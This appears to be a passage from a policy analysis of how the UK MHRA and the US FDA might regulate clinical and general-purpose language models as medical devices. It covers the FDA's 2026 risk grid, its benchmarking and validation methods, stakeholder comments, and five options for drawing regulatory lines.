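Device makers are expected to document how their software was developed, and commonly follow the standard BS EN 62304. This is difficult for companies that build devices on general-purpose models, because the necessary documents may not exist or the company may not have them. The MHRA warned in 2023 that many open-source language models would count as "software of unknown provenance" when used in a device. A company that trained its own medical model would at least have access to its own records, which is a regulatory advantage of specialisation that benchmarks don't measure. But a company that tunes another developer's model may still lack records for the base model.

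Once software counts as a device, its class determines who checks it. In class I, the maker itself declares that the product complies, while class IIa and above require certification by an outside body. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" goes into a higher class, but participants in the MHRA workshop were unsure what this means for a language model. For example, they asked whether telling users they are anaemic is a diagnosis when telling them they have low iron might not be. TORTUS, a scribe in the same programme, is currently self-declared as class I, and its maker has difficulty identifying when extra features would turn documentation into decision support.

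The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission reported on these problems a year later. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Commission found that the current approach was designed largely for static products that a regulator can assess once. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another.

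According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission also found that many AI products are self-declared class I devices, the lowest class. This leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and some products may need more scrutiny before anyone uses them. Buyers therefore cannot assume that an outside body has assessed a "registered medical device". In research for the Commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and 61% thought its clinical evidence requirements were insufficient.

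The Commission wants a clearer definition of when software is a device, among other reforms. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This did not amend the 2002 regulations, so for now a company selling a language model in Great Britain must still start with what it claims the product is for.

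## Whether a separate category for clinical language models still makes sense

The case against specialised products ends with a claim about regulation. If general-purpose models answer medical questions as well as clinical tools do, regulators supposedly have no good reason to put the two in separate categories. The claim about scores is doubtful, because clinical tools came out ahead in two of the three comparisons that used clinical queries. But suppose it is true. The conclusion still depends on a second premise:

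1. General-purpose models perform as well as clinical tools.
2. Regulators have separate categories because the two perform differently.
3. So the separate categories have lost their basis.

Device law in the US, the EU and Britain has a category for medical devices but no separate one for clinical language models. It classifies products mainly by their intended purpose, not by how well they score on tests.

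A rival view is that the category is still needed when general-purpose and specialised models perform equally well, because it makes a particular company responsible for the product and requires that company to produce evidence for its claims. A kitchen scale may be as accurate as a pharmacy's, but a pharmacist weighing out a drug needs to know that somebody has checked the scale and will answer for it if it is wrong.

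Regulators also need a continuing source of evidence on whether the two kinds of model perform equally well. Oermann and colleagues tested particular versions on 100 hospital queries, and newer general-purpose and clinical models have since come out. Nobody has a duty to repeat the study. If a regulator stopped requiring evidence because of one favourable study, it would soon know very little about the products on sale.

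If general-purpose and clinical models score equally well and doctors use them in the same way, it is hard to justify demanding evidence from only one kind of supplier. A regulator could remove that inconsistency by relaxing the rules for clinical tools or by extending them to general-purpose models, but equal scores are not a reason to choose one over the other.

### The FDA's two axes

The most detailed official thinking on this is in the US FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA says it is not proposing any policy change or telling companies what evidence to include in future applications. Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical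 Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance came years after a 2021 action plan.

The fullest public account of the contents is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and has lobbied for some of the ideas, so its enthusiasm needs discounting, but it quotes the text at length. The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four levels:

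1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as urging someone to go to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely by itself.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. On this scheme, suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash carries little risk. Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin carries much more, even though the system only provides information in both cases. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

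A disclaimer would not lower a function's position. If a system tells someone to change a dose and adds that they should talk to their doctor, the FDA would still treat the output as directing an action. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the answer.

The agency would also count unnecessary alarm as a harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 30 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed emergencies, but 970 people would make a needless trip and lengthen the queue for the other 30.

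*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme with ISO 14971, the standard device makers use to manage risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently a system acts, the less chance anyone has to catch an error before it reaches a patient.

Neither axis measures how well the model performs. A general-purpose model and a medically tuned one that both advise patients on insulin would have the same position, even if one made half as many mistakes. The position would affect how much evidence the maker needs, and the model's performance would determine whether that evidence was good enough. If general-purpose models score well, that would be a reason to expect them to pass, but their makers would still have to provide the evidence.

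Covington notes that the FDA does not say which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The first gap matters most for general-purpose chatbots, because the grid applies only to products that are already devices.

### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to pre-sale evidence. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), quotes the agency as saying that it took inspiration "at a high level" from how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Examiners can test a doctor or a chatbot on only a sample of the situations or questions either might meet.

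The company would first benchmark the product by running it through many test cases, without involving patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the product's role; expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
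| Generalisability | Consistency when the wording or order changes; performance for different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning safely, noticing when a software tool has failed, and waiting for a person before irreversible steps |

These tests would cover much that MedQA leaves out. Refusing too often would count as a failure, so a company could not drop refusals from the average, as Oermann and colleagues did. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks suffer from contamination, scores too close to the maximum to be informative, and questions that do not represent real use.

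The graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of the model inside it. For a product built on GPT, neither HealthBench's usual grader nor the panel of three models in the *Nature Medicine* study would qualify.

The FDA describes five methods for clinical confirmation, the step after benchmarking. A company could run the product on past patients' data, run it during real care without showing clinicians its output (shadow deployment), have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the product's answers to real cases. The fifth and most demanding method is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial. The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study.

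The choice among these methods matters a great deal for products that advise the public. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, models usually named a relevant condition when tested alone, but they did not help ordinary people name one. Past data might reveal that patients describe symptoms vaguely. But shadow deployment cannot show what people do with advice, because nobody sees it, and neither can tests with actors, who follow a script and do not have to decide whether to go to hospital. Of the five methods, only a prospective study would directly measure whether users act on what they read, so a company selling to the public should need a strong reason to skip it.

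It is also hard to decide what to compare open-ended answers with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. The NYU physicians agreed about individual answers only slightly more often than chance would predict, so consensus may be hard to reach on many questions. A median clinician's performance is easier to define, but measuring it requires testing a group of clinicians on the same cases, which few benchmarks in this field have done.

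The agency's most contentious question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarking and clinicians' reviews of sampled answers. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Both points are reasonable, but monitoring finds a fault only after the product has given patients bad advice. It also works only if somebody looks at the results and can withdraw the product quickly.

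The FDA is already trying something similar in a small pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first getting the agency's authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Lenz doubts the idea will spread, because earlier FDA guidance also allowed later data to fill gaps in the evidence, but the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

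### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. If two companies built insulin advisers on the same version of GPT, each would have to test its own product, because their instructions, sources and screens would differ. A company could not rely on GPT's exam scores or on having tuned the model on medical text.

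Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator is a good argument for this rule, because a score for the model alone would have missed what the orchestrator added.

Another difficulty with the rule is that the company responsible for the device may know little about the model inside it. The FDA has suggested a voluntary "foundation model device master file", in which a developer such as OpenAI would give the agency confidential information about a model. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and a promise to announce updates.

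Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A company that makes gelatine capsules may not want to reveal the ingredients to the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know them. A file would not amount to approval of the model. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

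A voluntary scheme may attract few developers, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer win customers, since a device maker choosing between two similar models would prefer the one that made its application easier. That incentive is probably weak for the largest developers, whose sales depend little on device makers. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, so providing a file would help companies that may compete with it. A device maker with a large order could insist on a file as a condition of the contract, but a start-up could not.

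### Comments from industry, clinicians and patients

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments and describes the advice as conflicting. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the contributors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of foundation model developers, device makers and health systems. It is a compromise between members with different interests, so it does not show what OpenAI or Google would ask for on their own. The Chamber supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs. It opposes using them to decide which products are devices or which route to market they take, since existing law already covers both.

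The Chamber also thinks the line between giving information and directing an action is too vague, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine. Without them, two companies might classify the same function differently. The Chamber also warns against sharp changes in duties between categories. If a slight change of wording greatly reduced a company's duties, the company would have a reason to change the wording without reducing the risk.

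The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about products for patients, arguing that the agency should not presume a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The contrast is fair, but the British trial better supports the FDA's caution, since users often failed to pick out the right suggestion from a conversation. The preparation tool is safer because a clinician will see the patient before anything happens, but this protection is lost if the patient never makes the appointment.

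Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers clearly stand to benefit from this, but they also have a point, because suppliers' published terms often disclaim responsibility for wrong answers and a doctor cannot inspect a model's training. However, a maker cannot control whether a hospital trains its staff, gives the product the right records or notices a dangerous pattern of use.

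Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, proposes a more practical division of responsibility. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep performing well, which in her experience does not always happen, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

According to Targeted News Service, the Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep its rigorous review of evidence before sale and to strengthen monitoring of products afterwards, rather than trade one for the other. Its members include many of the hospitals that would be the first to discover a product's faults if that review were weakened.

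Some of these disagreements are older than the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to market. MedTech Dive found the same pattern in more than 100 comments on a separate consultation about monitoring AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting of problems after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted no new requirements.

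Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, has also raised a problem that the two axes do not cover. He told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. The people he represents may never use a product that meets the definition of a device.

### Does the FDA have the authority?

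In the US, states license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical products. A system that takes a history, reaches a diagnosis and prescribes a drug does not fit neatly into this division. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. The FDA says its paper does not address whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers.

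The argument for FDA authority is that the legal definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosis or treatment, with no exception for a product that does what a doctor used to do. Insulin calculators, such as the one in UpDoc's product, already take over part of a doctor's work, and the FDA clears them as devices.

The argument against a separate category is strongest for systems with a very broad role. An insulin calculator has one stated use, and the FDA can test whether it does that job. If the agency declared a system competent in general medicine, it would come close to granting a licence to practise, which is the states' responsibility. State law also generally determines who may prescribe, so FDA clearance might establish that an autonomous prescribing system was safe without giving anyone the right to let it prescribe.

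The seriousness of the conflict depends partly on what "competency" means. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that they fit within the FDA's existing processes. She sees more need for new powers over monitoring after sale. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because a general claim of competence suggests human-like ability. It would have the FDA test specific tasks instead, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This would also keep the FDA further from the states' jurisdiction, though a company could eventually list so many tasks that they covered most of general practice.

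### Five ways to draw the line

One option is to keep regulating models by their intended use, as current law does. The Chamber and AdvaMed broadly want to build on this approach, and the FDA says in its paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The best argument for the approach is that a company that profits from a medical claim should have to support it. It also spares regulators from assessing every general-purpose model for every possible use. The main objection is that companies can avoid making medical claims and still keep customers who use their products for medical purposes. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

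One option is to classify systems by function and risk, whoever supplies them. Abinader's proposal for chatbots leans towards this, and participants in the MHRA's workshop favoured a version of it. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight, though that does not necessarily mean regulating products that make no medical claims. The argument for classifying by function is that a patient who takes the wrong dose on a system's advice is harmed equally however the system is labelled. But a general-purpose chatbot can attempt almost any medical function. If a regulator judged it by the riskiest one, the developer would have to prove it safe across most of medicine or make it refuse medical requests, which would leave some people with no advice at all.

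One option is to license AI as states license clinicians. The FDA cites three articles as inspiration: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Licensing suits systems with open-ended uses. The American Hospital Association has complained, 24x7 reports, that the usual route to market limits how many uses a company can apply for at once, but a licence could cover a whole field of practice. It could also start with supervised work and require regular reassessment, as medical careers do. The main objection is that an exam predicts less about a model than about a person, since a model can pass and still make mistakes that no qualified doctor would. A model also has no career to lose, so a licensing board could not discipline it as it does a doctor.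 The board would have to penalise a company instead, and would first have to decide which company is responsible.

Regulators could put duties on the foundation model developer. The EU's AI Act already does this to some extent, and master files would be a voluntary American version. Healthcare provider groups want "developers" to be accountable, which could mean the company that trained the model or the company that made the medical tool, and these are often different. The best argument for involving the model's developer is that only it knows the training data and can correct a fault in every product at once. But it may know nothing about a particular product. If a hospital tells a model to answer in one sentence and the model then omits a warning, the developer could hardly have tested for that.

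Another option is to leave more to hospitals and the market, though few organisations argue for this outright. The Chamber leans towards fewer fixed requirements but still supports FDA review, and the Trump administration has called for removing rules that slow AI adoption. Hospitals know their own patients and can compare products on local questions, which national exams can't test. They could also adopt a useful product without waiting years for a regulator. But few hospitals could check enough answers to rule out rare but serious errors, and provider groups are asking the FDA to give this work to somebody else. Hospital checks also wouldn't cover people who use a chatbot at home.

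### The positions on four cases

The table shows what each position implies in four situations: a company sells one model under two labels, a general chatbot with a disclaimer gives the same advice as a device, a conversation gradually shifts from giving information to giving instructions, and a developer replaces a model overnight.

| Position | Two labels | Disclaimer | Drift | Overnight update |
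|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Only the version with a medical purpose is a device | Chatbot stays outside unless its design or marketing shows a medical purpose | Depends on whether the maker invited or tolerated it | Purpose is unchanged, so other rules must cover the update |
| Function and risk | Same rules for the same function | Same rules as the device | Riskiest point of a realistic conversation decides | Category is unchanged, so other rules must cover the update |
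| Licence | One licence could cover both | Chatbot needs a licence | System has exceeded its permitted scope | New version must be reassessed |
| Developer duties | Same duties for both | Developer must test foreseeable medical use | Developer must limit drift in the model | Developer must announce the change |
| Hospitals and market | Hospital tests what it buys | Home user has no protection beyond general law | Hospital can review its logs | Contract must require notice |

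Judging by these cases, a separate category for medical products still makes sense, but rules based on intended use need two additions. Developers whose general chatbots answer very large numbers of health questions should have to meet some minimum safety requirements, whatever they say the chatbots are for. Developers that supply a model for use in a medical device should also have to announce changes to the model.

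A separate category for clinical language models still makes sense if it is based on what companies promise users. The best argument for abolishing it seems to be that a company can sell one model under two labels. Suppose a company offers the same system to businesses as an office assistant and to patients as a treatment adviser. Only the treatment adviser is a medical device, although both would give identical answers. That would be absurd if the category were a judgement about quality, but the difference is that the company has invited only patients to rely on the system for treatment.

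If regulators classified models only by what they can do, they would also lose the distinction US law makes between recommendations for doctors and the same recommendations for patients. That distinction is worth keeping because a doctor is more likely to spot a mistake.

Regulating by intended use works least well when a product carries a disclaimer. A patient might ask two systems how to change their insulin dose. A cleared device calculates the answer from the doctor's plan. A general chatbot gives the same number and adds that it is not a substitute for medical advice. The FDA's principle about disclaimers may not help here, because it applies to devices and the chatbot may not be one. The company that tested its product therefore has duties that the maker of the untested chatbot avoids.

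Classifying by function would remove this unfairness but have a serious drawback, because many of the health questions people ask ChatGPT are harmless, or urgent, or both too vague for a specialised product and too small for a doctor. A narrower duty would do more good. The FDA could apply its tests for recognising emergencies to any chatbot with many health users, without treating it as a device for every disease it can discuss. The developer would have to publish how often the chatbot missed an emergency and how often it raised a false alarm. This would probably need new legislation in the US, since the FDA's powers depend on the product being a device.

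In the third case, someone asks a wellness chatbot what blood pressure readings mean. They then type in their own readings, say they feel dizzy, and ask whether to take tonight's tablet. The chatbot tells them to skip it. Each reply follows naturally from the one before, and a reviewer who looked only at the opening question would see just general information. The FDA's proposal to test whole, realistic conversations is clearly better than testing single questions, and it would work under any of the five positions.

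The harder problem is deciding how much drift is too much. The MHRA does not treat an occasional unintended output as giving a product a new purpose, which is sensible for a scribe used in a few clinics. But if one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users received an instruction like this, that would be 23,000 people a week. For systems this widely used, the number of people affected seems a better guide than the rate to whether the developer must act, even if the rate is the better guide to what the product is for.

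No system of product categories can deal with an overnight update, because the update leaves a product's label, function and position on the two axes unchanged. Lenz points out that current quality rules require new checks after release when a maker changes its design, but a generative system's performance may shift without any distinct change by the maker. The company selling the device may not know that its supplier has replaced the model. The FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such updates.

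Monitoring alone would be slow to detect a harmful update. Suppose an update doubles a hospital product's rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, doctors ask it 1,000 questions a day, and reviewers check 100 of the answers each day. Among the 1,000 answers checked after ten days, they would expect about 10 serious errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 16 or more errors, they will catch the change more than 80% of the time, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then the product will have given 10,000 answers, with about 100 more serious errors than the old model would have made.

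Rerunning a large benchmark every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, could reveal the change by the next morning, but only if the benchmark covered the kind of error that had become more common. It is safer to test the new model before any patient or doctor uses it. The device maker needs advance notice and access to the old version until testing is finished, and only the foundation model developer can provide these.
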